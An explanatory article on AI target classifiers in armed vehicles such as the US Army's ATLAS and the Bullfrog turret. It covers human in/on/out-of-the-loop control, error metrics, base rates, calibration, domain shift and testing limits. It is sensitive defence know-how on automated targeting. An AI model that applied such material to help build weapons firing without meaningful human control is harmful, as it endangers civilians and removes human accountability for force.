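# AI target classification in armed vehicles and meaningful human control

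## What a targeting chain is and where a classifier enters it

AI target classification uses trained software to find objects in an armed vehicle's sensor data and label them, for example as "tank" or "truck". The software that assigns the labels is a classifier, a model that learned its categories from example images and gives each label a score. Armies are connecting classifiers to the sights and guns of tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, ground robots and drones. Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. Whether a vehicle with a classifier meets that demand depends on its targeting chain, the steps from finding an object to firing at it and checking the result.

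The US Army calls a vehicle crew's version of this the "direct fire kill chain", direct fire meaning fire at something the shooter can see. *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*, a notice on the military equipment site Soldier Systems, quotes the Army's definition of the chain as a series of interconnected tasks that apply combat power to "a confirmed threat". Much of the dispute over AI in armed vehicles is about how much of the confirming may be left to software.

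### One engagement by a tank crew

The M1 Abrams, the main US tank, has a crew of four: a commander, a gunner, a loader and a driver. *M1 Tank Gunnery* (Meade, 1989), a study for the US Army Research Institute, split their work into acquiring a target, engaging it and assessing the result. The study is old, but its unusually detailed account of a crew working without a classifier makes it a good baseline.

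In one of Meade's examples, the commander is searching his sector and notices movement in a tree line about 2,000 metres ahead. He turns the turret towards it so that the gunner can look. At threefold magnification, the gunner recognises a wheeled vehicle but cannot yet tell its model or which side it belongs to. He switches to tenfold magnification and identifies an enemy anti-tank missile carrier. He ranks it "dangerous" because its weapon can defeat armour. It would be "most dangerous" if it were firing, preparing to fire or pointing that weapon at the tank. The commander then decides to engage.

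He gives his decision as a fire command, a short spoken order that can include the weapon or ammunition, the target and the range, and normally ends with the word "fire". The loader loads the round. The gunner measures the range with a laser, the ballistic computer works out the aim, the system adds a lead if the gunner is tracking a moving target, and the gunner fires. The crew watch for the effect of the shot, then correct and fire again, pick another target or go back to searching. Software has helped to aim tank guns for decades. A classifier is used earlier in the chain, when the crew work out what they are looking at.

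Crews do not always follow these steps in order. A crew that comes out of a narrow pass and meets an enemy tank at 500 metres goes straight to identification and the decision to fire. In another of Meade's cases, a platoon leader suspects that enemy troops hold a piece of ground and orders his tanks to fire at it to find out. The crews then fire at a location without having recognised or identified anything. Meade also treats the identification step as satisfied when any target in a given area is presumed to be an enemy. This matters when comparing software with people, because the human baseline includes shots at things nobody had identified.

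The U.S. Army's *Tank Platoon* (2012) requires every tank commander to confirm that a target is hostile before issuing a fire command, because in many situations a lack of positive identification is the primary cause of fratricide, the killing of one's own side. A recent Army article on crew training, the U.S. Army's *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025), also requires the commander to identify the threat positively before giving the order to fire. The article pairs this requirement with a weapons control status, "weapons free", that covers targets the crew have not positively identified as friendly. An unknown object meets the "weapons free" standard but has not been identified as hostile. A human commander can hesitate over such an object, but a designer who wants software to apply both rules has to decide in advance how the software will treat it.

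### What software can take over

The table lists each step, who performs it in a conventional crew, and what software built around a classifier could do instead.

| Step | Conventional crew | Possible software contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Each member watches a sector | Continuous scan of the camera or thermal image |
| Detect | Whoever notices movement, dust, smoke or light | A cue to look at one spot |
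| Locate | The commander, by pointing the gun | A direction to the object |
| Recognise | Usually the gunner, through the sight | A label such as "tank" or "truck", with a score |
| Identify | The gunner looks; the commander confirms that the target is hostile | Perhaps the model of vehicle; the side it belongs to only with further evidence |
| Rank by danger | Gunner and commander | An order of priority, under rules that people wrote beforehand |
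| Decide | The commander | A decision to fire, if designers attach a firing rule to the label |
| Aim | The gunner, with the fire-control system | Tracking, range and lead, much of it automatic already |
| Fire | Normally the gunner, on the commander's order | A firing signal |
| Assess | The crew | A fresh look at the same spot and a new label |

The word "classify" causes confusion in this field because it has two meanings. Meade's crews "classify" a target when they rank it by the danger it poses to them. A machine-learning classifier sorts objects into categories, which is closest to what Meade calls recognition. The classifier can label a tank correctly without information about whose tank it is or where its gun is pointing.

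The crew's vocabulary is no more detailed than a classifier's. In a fire command, "tank" covers any tank or tank-like target and "truck" covers any unarmoured vehicle. But by the time a commander calls out "tank", he has normally decided that the vehicle is an enemy and that his crew should shoot it now. A classifier's "tank" label includes neither judgement. If both armies use the same model of vehicle, even a perfect label doesn't show which side the vehicle is on.

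Descriptions of "AI targeting" tend to conflate cues, labels and confidence scores. A cue marks a spot for the crew to look at. A wrong cue distracts them for a few seconds, which may be dangerous if the real threat is elsewhere. A label assigns the object to a category. A wrong label can mislead whoever reads it, though that person may still catch the mistake. The model also computes a confidence score for the label, but a score of 0.93 does not by itself mean a 93 per cent chance that the label is right.

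A classifier's output alone is not a decision to fire. Somebody has to write a rule that turns labels into shots, such as one that fires the gun at any object inside a certain area with a certain label and a score above a certain threshold. People choose the label, threshold and area, often long before the engagement. Once the rule is running, a wrong label can cause the gun to fire at the wrong target without anyone intervening.

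### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's place in this process as in, on or out of "the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the American usage. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator monitors it and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

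If a tank's sight draws boxes around possible targets but the gunner still fires on the commander's order, the system has a human in the loop. The US Army's ATLAS prototype works this way. The Congressional Research Service also counts "fire and forget" missiles as human-in-the-loop weapons, because a person chose the target even though the missile steers itself there.

The Bullfrog is a gun turret that the American company Allen Control Systems sells mainly as a defence against small drones. Janes, a defence publisher, describes it as fully autonomous with a human on the loop, and says it can detect, track, identify and engage targets. The operator can sit inside the vehicle or at a remote console. Roaten, in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*, reported a $1.5 million Army contract to put the machine-gun version on combat vehicles for counter-drone tests. Janes has also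 reported an agreement to supply the turret for a US Marine Corps air-defence system built on a light vehicle.

Clear public examples of vehicles with the human out of the loop are harder to find. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, uses the example of a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area. An uncrewed vehicle carrying that gun would be of this type if someone switched the gun on and left. This vehicle is hypothetical because public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks, as the Turkish broadcaster A News noted in November 2026.

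The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is blurry. *Warfare* treats it as a difference of degree, because the commander who switched on the sentry gun can also switch it off. The entry adds that people can oversee the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, but cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as the machines. One machine-gun version of the Bullfrog fires 850 rounds a minute, according to a company figure reported by Janes. If it fired continuously and the supervisor took two seconds to stop it, it would fire about 28 rounds in that time. A human on the loop is useful only if there is time between the machine's selection of a target and the shot, and if the supervisor has useful information to look at in that time.

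Authors also use the labels differently. *Warfare* describes systems with a human on the loop as semi-autonomous, such as a self-aiming rifle that times its own shots but fires only at a target a human has selected. In American usage, that rifle has a human *in* the loop, which is what "semi-autonomous" means there. Asking who selects the target and who can still stop the shot is more useful than asking which label a manufacturer uses.

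### The same classifier in all three

The Bullfrog also shows that the classifier itself determines little about how much control a human has. Army Recognition's *US turns to AI-powered Bullfrog turret to address growing threat*, published in 2024, describes a semi-autonomous mode and a fully autonomous one, with the human in the loop or on the loop. Judging by the published description, both modes use the same software. The article is trade-press coverage, not an independent test, but the claim that one classifier can serve both modes needs little proof.

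Suppose a classifier labels an object "drone" with a score of 0.93. If the label only appears on a screen, and the gun does not fire until someone selects the target and orders the shot, a human is in the loop. If a firing rule instead connects the label to the motors that aim the gun and to its trigger, and the operator has a stop button, the operator is on the loop. If the button is removed, or the radio link to it fails while the gun keeps firing, nobody is in the loop or on it. The classifier makes the same mistakes on the same images in all these cases, and only the consequences differ.

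The rules for using a weapon matter as much as its wiring. A commander can forbid the automatic mode near a village, or allow it for ten minutes against drones only. But if he orders the crew to fire at every cue, a turret with a human in the loop will behave much like an automatic one. An inspector could not tell from the classifier alone which of these weapons it belonged to.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

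Much military AI does not fire weapons. A decision support system analyses data and gives people information or recommendations, and people decide what to do with them. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Neither definition depends on how advanced the software is. A News points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI, and that a remotely operated drone may leave every targeting decision to its operator. Software that puts labels in a tank gunner's sight is decision support for a single vehicle.

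SIPRI's 2025 study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* compares the two technologies across the phases of targeting and examines how each shapes the human role in decisions to use force. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides decision support into systems that process intelligence and systems that recommend targets. Within weapon systems, it discusses "last mile targeting", in which a system that has limited autonomy, or has lost contact with its operator, completes the attack. Such cases are hard to classify. A drone that keeps following the truck its operator chose is still carrying out a human selection, but if it loses the truck and picks another, it has selected the target itself.

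According to a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a misidentification by an autonomous weapon causes harm directly, while with decision support the risk of harm is indirect. That seems right, but the protection depends on how well the person between the software and the weapon catches errors. The post gives the example of software that looks for temporary command centres and mistakes a peaceful gathering for enemy activity because it lacks training data on local customs. An officer who knows the area might catch that mistake, but one who has a few seconds and the same picture on a screen might not.

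The argument draws on two bodies of rules. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties may fight a war. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states act by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

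International humanitarian law (IHL) already applies to every vehicle described here, however its systems are connected. A correct label is therefore only part of what a lawful shot requires. Someone has to make the other judgments, either at the moment of firing or when setting the rules beforehand. This leaves open which of those decisions stay with a person and whether that person can make them well.

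## How a classifier labels a target and how its errors are counted

A classifier produces a label and a score, and both can be wrong. How often they are wrong depends partly on the software and partly on what is in front of the vehicle, so a crew can learn very little from a single accuracy figure.

### From image to label

The process starts with a camera. A visible-light camera records reflected light, as a phone does. A thermal infrared camera mostly records the heat that objects give off, so it also works at night, and a warm engine stands out against cold ground. In *YOLOatr*, a study of target recognition in infrared video, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) call thermal infrared the predominant type of imaging on ground-based tactical vehicles. But weather and time of day change how strongly a vehicle stands out in a thermal image, and a distant vehicle may cover too few pixels to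 show the features that distinguish one type from another.

Next, a detector searches the image for candidate objects. Most recent detectors are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on example images. The network draws a box around each candidate and computes a score for every category on its list, such as "tank", "truck" or "car". The software keeps the category with the highest score, but drops the box if that score is below a threshold. Some designs find objects first and label them afterwards. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular family of detectors, does both in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video.

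The list of categories limits what the software can identify. If the list includes "tank" and "truck" but not "combine harvester", the software will either ignore a harvester or give it a wrong label, sometimes with a high score. Designers can add a category for unfamiliar objects, but they can't show the network every unfamiliar object in advance.

A video camera may take 30 images a second. A tracker links the boxes in successive images that probably show the same object, so the crew see one moving tank instead of 30. Designers can also make the software wait until a label has held for several images before alerting anyone. This filters out brief errors, such as a flare of heat that looks like an engine. It doesn't help much with a farm vehicle that resembles a gun carrier from the front, because the vehicle will resemble one in the next 30 images too.

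### Training images and why they are scarce

To train a detector, people collect images, draw a box around each object and label it. The training procedure then adjusts the network until its boxes and labels match the ones people made. The images should show each type of vehicle from many angles and distances, in different weather, in the open and partly hidden, as seen by the kind of camera the armed vehicle will carry. They also have to include many things that are not targets. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) reports that including images of birds helped some drone detectors but may also have made the training data less like the real task.

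Labelled images of civilian objects are abundant. Most developers of public detectors start with MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) lists its size as 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects.

Military collections are tiny by comparison. For *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues gathered 959 photographs of 15 vehicle types from the web, which left them 24 of each type for training. They say that outsiders have little access to operational imagery, and that photographing vehicles across the relevant viewpoints, distances and settings is expensive or impossible. Safdar and colleagues attribute the lack of infrared data to confidentiality.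 Tweedell's US Army Research Laboratory slides, *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, describe relevant, labelled military data as extremely difficult to obtain. An enemy's newest vehicle is likely to be the rarest in any collection, since the enemy has good reason to prevent it from being photographed.

Safdar and colleagues used a US Army infrared collection that they describe as the largest public one for ground vehicles. Its makers filmed military and civilian vehicles in a desert, by day and night, at nine distances between 1,000 and 5,000 metres. Each vehicle drove in a circle so the camera recorded it from every side. This produced more than 300,000 images, but they all show one kind of landscape, and successive images in a video are nearly identical.

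Fokkinga and colleagues measured how much a few extra training photographs improve a detector. They trained one to tell the 15 types apart and tested it on 449 other photographs. Its score was its mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects and mislabels fewer of them. The detector scored 62.9 when trained on 8 real photographs of each type and 83.1 when trained on 24. Trained only on computer-rendered images, 150 of each type, it scored only 26.6, but adding those images to the 24 real ones raised the score to 87.9. Most of the photographs were close-ups, so these scores are not a good guide to how well the detector would identify a vehicle two kilometres away.

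Labels also depend on the judgement of whoever wrote them. The study's vehicle overview lists the CV90, a Swedish infantry fighting vehicle, under "battle tank". This did not affect the test, which used the 15 individual types, but a detector trained on the broader groups would label CV90s as battle tanks.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a vehicle's camera passes over 1,000 objects in a day. Twenty are enemy armour. The other 980 are cars, tractors, sheds, friendly vehicles and so on. The system is right about 98% of each group. On average, it produces these results:

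| | Flagged as enemy armour | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy armour | 19.6 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Anything else | 19.6 | 960.4 | 980 |
| Total | 39.2 | 960.8 | 1,000 |

A real target that the system flags is a true positive, and any other object that it flags is a false positive. A real target that it fails to flag is a false negative, or a miss. An object that it rightly leaves alone is a true negative. Testers combine these counts in several ways:

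- Recall is the share of real targets that the system flags: 19.6 out of 20, or 98%. Radar and infrared engineers call it the probability of detection.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system flags: 19.6 out of 980, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are right: 19.6 out of 39.2, or 50%.
- Accuracy is the share of all objects that the system judges correctly: 980 out of 1,000, or 98%.

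So half the alerts from a "98% accurate" system are false, without any fault in the software. The other objects outnumber the targets 49 to one, and 2% of a large group can be as many as 98% of a small one. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the same recall and false-alarm rate, a classifier's precision is 98% if half of the objects are targets and about 9% if only two in 1,000 are. An army could honestly test a system on an even mix of targets and other objects, then send it to a sector where targets are that rare and find that about nine in ten of its alerts are false.

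Accuracy is the least informative of these measures. Software that never flagged anything would also score 98% in this example, because it would be right about the 980 objects that are not enemy armour.

Whether a precision of 50% is acceptable depends on what happens after the alert. This system would be an excellent search aid because it reduces 1,000 objects to about 39 and misses a real target only once every two and a half days. The crew can reject the false alerts, provided they examine the alerts before accepting them. If the rule is to fire on these alerts, half of the engagements will be against something other than enemy armour.

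Published figures are hard to compare unless a buyer knows how each was calculated, because testers use the same terms for different things. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025), a radar paper, counts false alarms as a share of all non-targets, which gives 2% in the example. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), a paper on drone-detection systems, counts them as a share of all alarms, which gives 50%. Other testers count false alarms per image or per hour.

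### The 98% claim for the US Army's software

The US Army's aided target recognition (AiTR) software, part of its ATLAS prototype, finds and labels possible targets for a soldier, who decides whether to fire. *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, an undated article in The National Interest, reports that the software correctly recognises pictures of threats in "as much as" 98% of cases, a figure it attributes to General John Murray, then the head of Army Futures Command. Murray, a former gunner on a Bradley fighting vehicle, compared the software with soldiers, saying that those who could identify close to 70% of a set of flashcards of threats often became gunners.

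The claim omits both the measure and the test set. The 98% could be recall, precision or accuracy, and the system in the worked example has a recall and an accuracy of 98% but a precision of 50%. The wording suggests a test on pictures of threats. If the test, like the flashcards, included no pictures of harmless things, it could not have measured false alarms. "As much as" also sounds like a best result, not a typical one, and the article does not indicate whether the soldiers and the software looked at the same pictures. The figure may well be true of some test, but readers cannot tell from it what share of the alerts in a gunner's sight would be right.

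*C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025), a more recent Army public-affairs article, is no more informative about errors and gives no figures for missed or false targets. It describes an exercise in California in which small drones searched an area and sent possible targets back to soldiers. A squad leader called the system "a game changer". The programme's lead said the Army had not yet fielded AiTR.

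### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold, the score at which the software alerts the crew, removes low-scoring alerts, both true and false. The table compares three thresholds for the same 1,000 objects. The middle row is the worked example, and the recall and false-alarm figures in the other two rows are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Precision |
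|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| Middle | 98% | 2% | 19.6 | 19.6 | 50% |
| Low | 99.5% | 10% | 19.9 | 98 | 17% |

The best row depends on the circumstances. A crew who expect tanks in open desert might accept 98 false alerts a day to avoid missing a tank that could kill them. Near a town, or with a firing rule in place, even the two false alerts in the top row could lead to attacks on a family car and a friendly vehicle. People have to choose a row, usually before the engagement and with whatever test data they have.

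Those data go out of date. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies in which researchers tuned thresholds once, on images like the training images, and then applied them in changed conditions. In one, by Oksuz and colleagues, a detector was trained on one collection of road scenes and tested on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. Neither method could guarantee a particular miss rate in the new conditions. A threshold that gives 98% recall on a test range may give much less in fog, and the crew cannot easily notice, because missed objects do not appear on the screen.

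Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting average precision. They lower the threshold step by step, record the precision at each level of recall and average the results. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these averages over all categories. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box that a person drew, typically when the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. A stricter version averages the results over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. An mAP of 90% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the labels are right. The measure works well for comparing detectors on the same images, but an armed vehicle runs at one threshold, and mAP doesn't measure how many false alerts its crew would get at that threshold.

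### What the score means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors perform outside their training conditions, gives the example that detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. Testers check this by collecting all the detections with scores near 0.8 and calculating the share that are correct.

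Many detectors fail this check. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors built on neural networks are inherently miscalibrated, even on data like their training data. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network judged whether images contained a vehicle, and its scores were too close to 0 and 1. Engineers can correct such scores by fitting a curve that converts them to the frequencies actually observed. The correction is reliable only in conditions like those in which they fitted the curve.

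Calibration also depends on the mix of objects. Suppose engineers calibrate the system from the worked example on a test set in which half of the objects are tanks. In that set, 98% of alerts are correct, so the engineers assign each alert a probability of 98%. Among the 1,000 objects in the example, only half of the alerts are correct, even though the camera and network are the same. This is one way a score of 0.93 can be far from a 93% chance that the label is correct.

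A detector can also be well calibrated but detect poorly. It scores only the boxes it draws, so a tank it misses has no score to check. In the other study discussed in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated detectors for foggy street scenes. The scores became better calibrated, but the fog still made the detectors worse at locating objects.

### Why results fall in the field

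Domain shift is a difference between the conditions in which a classifier is trained and those in which it is used. As a military example, Tweedell writes that AiTR can fail when it encounters scenarios outside its training or when adversaries change their appearance or tactics.

A change in distance alone can make a detector much less accurate. Safdar and colleagues trained an infrared detector on four vehicles, two military and two civilian, at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. On other images from the same distances, it scored an mAP of 99.6%, the only one of these results given in the paper's abstract. At 3 kilometres, it scored 37.7%. It found 62% of the T-72 tanks at that distance, and about 30% of the boxes it labelled "T-72" were wrong, as were about 72% of those it labelled as a pickup truck.

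Even that figure mostly shows that the network can recognise scenes that were already in its training data. The collection has 18 one-minute videos of each vehicle, which works out at one by day and one by night for each distance. The training and test images for a given distance must therefore come from the same videos, in many cases a fraction of a second apart.

Clutter varies with terrain. The review *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) notes that the complicated shapes of buildings disturb detection in towns and that changing vegetation makes detection harder in the countryside. A detector trained only on desert videos has had little exposure to buildings or changing vegetation.

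Liezenga and colleagues, from the Dutch research institute TNO and several European arms companies and laboratories, tested how far civilian training data can substitute for military data. They ran eight families of public detectors on 3,316 images from 80 videos filmed in France and Norway. The videos showed people, civilian vehicles and real tanks, armoured carriers and self-propelled guns, sometimes in snow or rain or partly behind trees. The recordings were not public, so the detectors could not have been trained on them. The task was much easier than target recognition because the detectors only had to mark "person" or "vehicle", and tanks and family cars both counted as vehicles. Even so, the best average precision was only 29.3%. For small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10% on the stricter version of the measure.

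The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, because detectors sometimes drew a box around a tank's hull and left out the barrel. This reduced the overlap with the correct box, but a crew would still have seen the tank marked. The researchers conclude that training on military images remains crucial. An army that trains detectors on a large archive of its own images should get considerably better results than these.

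*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of partial cover by putting grey shapes over photographs of 18 types of military vehicle to imitate obstacles, rain and snow. One model labelled 81% of the unobstructed photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when grey bars hid about 80% of the picture, and by 60.2 points when imitation rain hid as much. Because the grey streaks only imitate rain and the researchers ran each test only once, the large drop is more informative than the exact figures.

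Camouflage causes a different kind of error. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles. Its mAP was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles of seven types and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close to the camera and still clearly visible, so the detector mainly had difficulty telling similar types apart. A crew could see a correctly placed box with the wrong label, which may be more dangerous than no box if the label names an enemy vehicle. The researchers acknowledge that their test set was small and uneven and that they tried only one detector.

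Some false alerts would remain even if the network never mistook one type of vehicle for another. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, and armies put captured vehicles back into service. A test that scores only vehicle types would count a correct "T-72" label on a friendly tank as a success. The National Interest reports that AiTR can distinguish a NATO tank from a Russian one in seconds, but this identifies the tank's side only if each side uses its own designs. A burnt-out tank may still look like a tank. Decoys are designed to look like real targets, and some civilian machinery with tracks and a long arm also resembles them. None of these experiments included decoys or scored which side a vehicle belonged to, so they offer no error rates for such cases.

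These results are not fully independent, because TNO researchers led all of the experiments except the infrared one, and the studies by Stein and colleagues and Fokkinga and colleagues appear to use largely the same photographs. The results also come from research models, not software in service, so they are better evidence that scores fall in new conditions than of how far a particular armed vehicle's scores would fall.

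### What a test would have to sample

A single absurd mistake proves little about a classifier's overall quality. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon. Testers can probably always find such a case, so the paper argues for judging quality statistically, on test cases that represent the conditions of use in their real proportions. To predict how many of a tank's alerts will be false, testers need a realistic mixture of tractors, sheds and friendly vehicles as well as the right types of enemy tank.

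Testing a weapon's classifier on objects in realistic proportions is not enough, because the sample can miss rare cases where an error would be grave. If one object in 5,000 is an ambulance, a representative sample of 1,000 objects will probably include none. Yet mistaking an ambulance for a target is far worse than mistaking a shed for one. Testers therefore also need a set made up of these rare cases, and they should report its results separately so that the average does not hide them.

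These sets have to be large. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A system that correctly labels 30 photographs of a bus could therefore still have an error rate as high as about 10%, and van Woerden and colleagues had only about 30 test photographs of each vehicle type. To show an error rate below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a mistake. A minute of video may contain 1,800 images of the same truck, but they count as little more than one independent trial. The test should also use the camera, threshold and tracker that will go into the vehicle, in places and on days that do not appear in the training data.

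Realistic test conditions are harder to define for combat than for civilian uses. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that testers of self-driving cars can list the relevant weather, road types and speeds fairly well in advance, whereas such a list is hard to make for a contested military setting. The paper is about command software, but the problem seems at least as serious for target recognition, because an enemy, unlike the weather, changes in response to a detector.

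*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also warns that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect, which leaves some foreseeable conditions untested. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as constraints on live tests. It wants simulation to supplement these tests, after rigorous checks that the results are credible. Such checks matter because detectors trained only on synthetic images often do worse on real infrared, as *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* notes, so the two kinds of image evidently differ in ways that affect a detector.

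According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), the Pentagon's core rules for buying software require test planning but contain less about statistical pass marks for AI or about performance when conditions change. Supplementary guidance from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides much of the missing detail. A project team that follows only the core rules could miss the questions that matter most for a classifier.

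### Why retraining reopens the question

When a detector does badly in new conditions, retraining it with new images often works. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs, and the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9. Its score on uncamouflaged vehicles did not fall.

However, training adjusts numbers that the network uses for many different objects, so an improvement in one area can come with a decline in another. When the same team used a training set better suited to one type of camouflage, the score for that type was higher (79.8 instead of 70.9), but the score for camouflaged vehicles overall was lower (64.9 instead of 69.9). Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on civilian drone images. The detector with the best overall result improved from 18.7% to 25.8% on views from the air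 but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on views from the ground, so the same update would help a drone unit and leave a tank crew with a worse detector.

A model's accuracy on clear photographs can also rise sharply while its accuracy in poor conditions barely changes. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained the final layer of a model, and its accuracy on clear photographs rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. Their measure of robustness to imitation snow, which divides average accuracy across all amounts of snow by accuracy on clear photographs, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after.

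Each retrained version needs the full set of tests, including those that the previous version passed, and testers have to check its threshold and calibration again. They also need new test images, because success on the old ones proves very little once engineers have added the test's failures to the training data. States with a legal duty to review new weapons also have to decide whether an update needs another review.

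Leaving the software unchanged is also risky, because seasons, landscapes and enemy vehicles change. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* proposes checking a model in use to detect when its scores stop matching outcomes. This requires finding out what the objects really were, which is easy enough for a traffic camera, but a tank crew that has fired at something two kilometres away may never learn whether the label was right.

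## From a label to a shot in a crewed vehicle

In a crewed vehicle, a screen, a set of controls and at least one person connect a classifier's label to the gun. The US Army's ATLAS prototype is the most fully described example because the Army showed it to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland on 28 October 2020, and two of them wrote detailed accounts of how it worked.

### What the operator sees and does

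C4ISRNET, a defence news site, describes a machine built from several projects. Its uncrewed turret carried a 50 mm automatic gun and sat on a General Dynamics test vehicle. An infrared camera on top of the turret rotated constantly to scan the range, and software searched its images for possible targets. Long cables ran from the vehicle to an M113 troop carrier behind it, which held the operator's station because the Army was planning a live-fire test and wanted the crew at a safe distance.

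When the software finds a possible target, it sends a still picture of it to a touchscreen. The pictures form a column on the left, and most of the screen shows what the gun is pointing at. The operator touches a picture, and the turret turns to aim the gun at the centre of that object. As it turns, the fire-control system recommends ammunition and a setting, such as a single shot or a burst. The operator can accept the recommendation and pull the trigger, change the settings first, or break off. After the shot, the operator touches the next picture. The sequence from detection to trigger can take seconds.

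A reporter for Breaking Defense, another defence news site, tried every step except firing, which the Army had disabled for visitors. The column on the screen showed dummies of enemy soldiers and vehicles, and a real pickup truck. When the reporter touched the soldiers, the system selected a burst of explosive rounds. For a vehicle, it recommended one armour-piercing round. If the label is wrong, the ammunition will therefore probably be wrong too, and a matching recommendation could make the mistake look more convincing. The article doesn't explain whether the engineers had meant the pickup to be a target. Fighters and farmers drive the same pickups, so the label "vehicle" doesn't distinguish between them.

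In today's Abrams, the crew search, turn the turret and set up the shot with manual controls. ATLAS automates much of the searching and turning and some of the setup. It also lets one person at one screen choose the target and fire. In a conventional crew, the gunner looks for targets and the commander confirms them. According to Breaking Defense, the Army wanted to use AI to combine those two jobs in its next generation of combat vehicles. The reporter doubted this was wise, because a crew also receives information from drones, ground robots, aircraft and satellites, and may need someone free to interpret it. Combining the jobs would also remove a second person's check on the target.

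### The 2019 notice and the change of name

ATLAS, which then stood for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, became public in February 2019, when the Army posted a notice asking companies and researchers for ideas. Inside Defense reported that the Army wanted vehicles to find, identify and engage targets at least three times as fast as crews could by hand.

On 26 February the news site Quartz reported on the notice under a headline about turning tanks into "AI-powered killing machines". Lieutenant General John Shanahan, head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had feared such coverage. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) reports that he contacted the Army within hours of the notice going online, although the Army had apparently never officially told his centre about the project.

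Part of the problem was that soldiers use some words more broadly than civilians do. They call a new infrared sight a "lethality" upgrade, and "engaging" a village elder can mean having tea with him. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, took the notice's words in their everyday sense. He told Breaking Defense that acquiring, identifying and engaging targets was essentially the UN's definition of lethal autonomy.

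The Army then revised the notice without changing what the engineers were building. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had suggested the revision, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019). In the new paragraph, which Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed, the Army stated that the programme remained subject to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and promised to check every use of machine learning against the department's legal and ethical standards.

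By the 2020 demonstration, the Army had changed "Automated" to "Aided". The new name appears without explanation in *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020), the caption to an Army video. "Aided" is closer to how the engineers had talked all along. In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), Don Reago, who ran the Army's night-vision laboratory, said the Army avoided the term "automated target recognition" because it played down the role of people.

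### What the engineers promised

Reago and his colleagues described four ways in which the crew would stay involved. The crew could switch ATLAS off. They would still train mainly to search with their own eyes and ears, and could put their heads out of the hatches. They could add objects to ATLAS's list or delete them. The gunner would look through the gun's sight, the most detailed close-up view available, before deciding whether to fire. The gun also physically could not fire unless a soldier pressed a palm switch.

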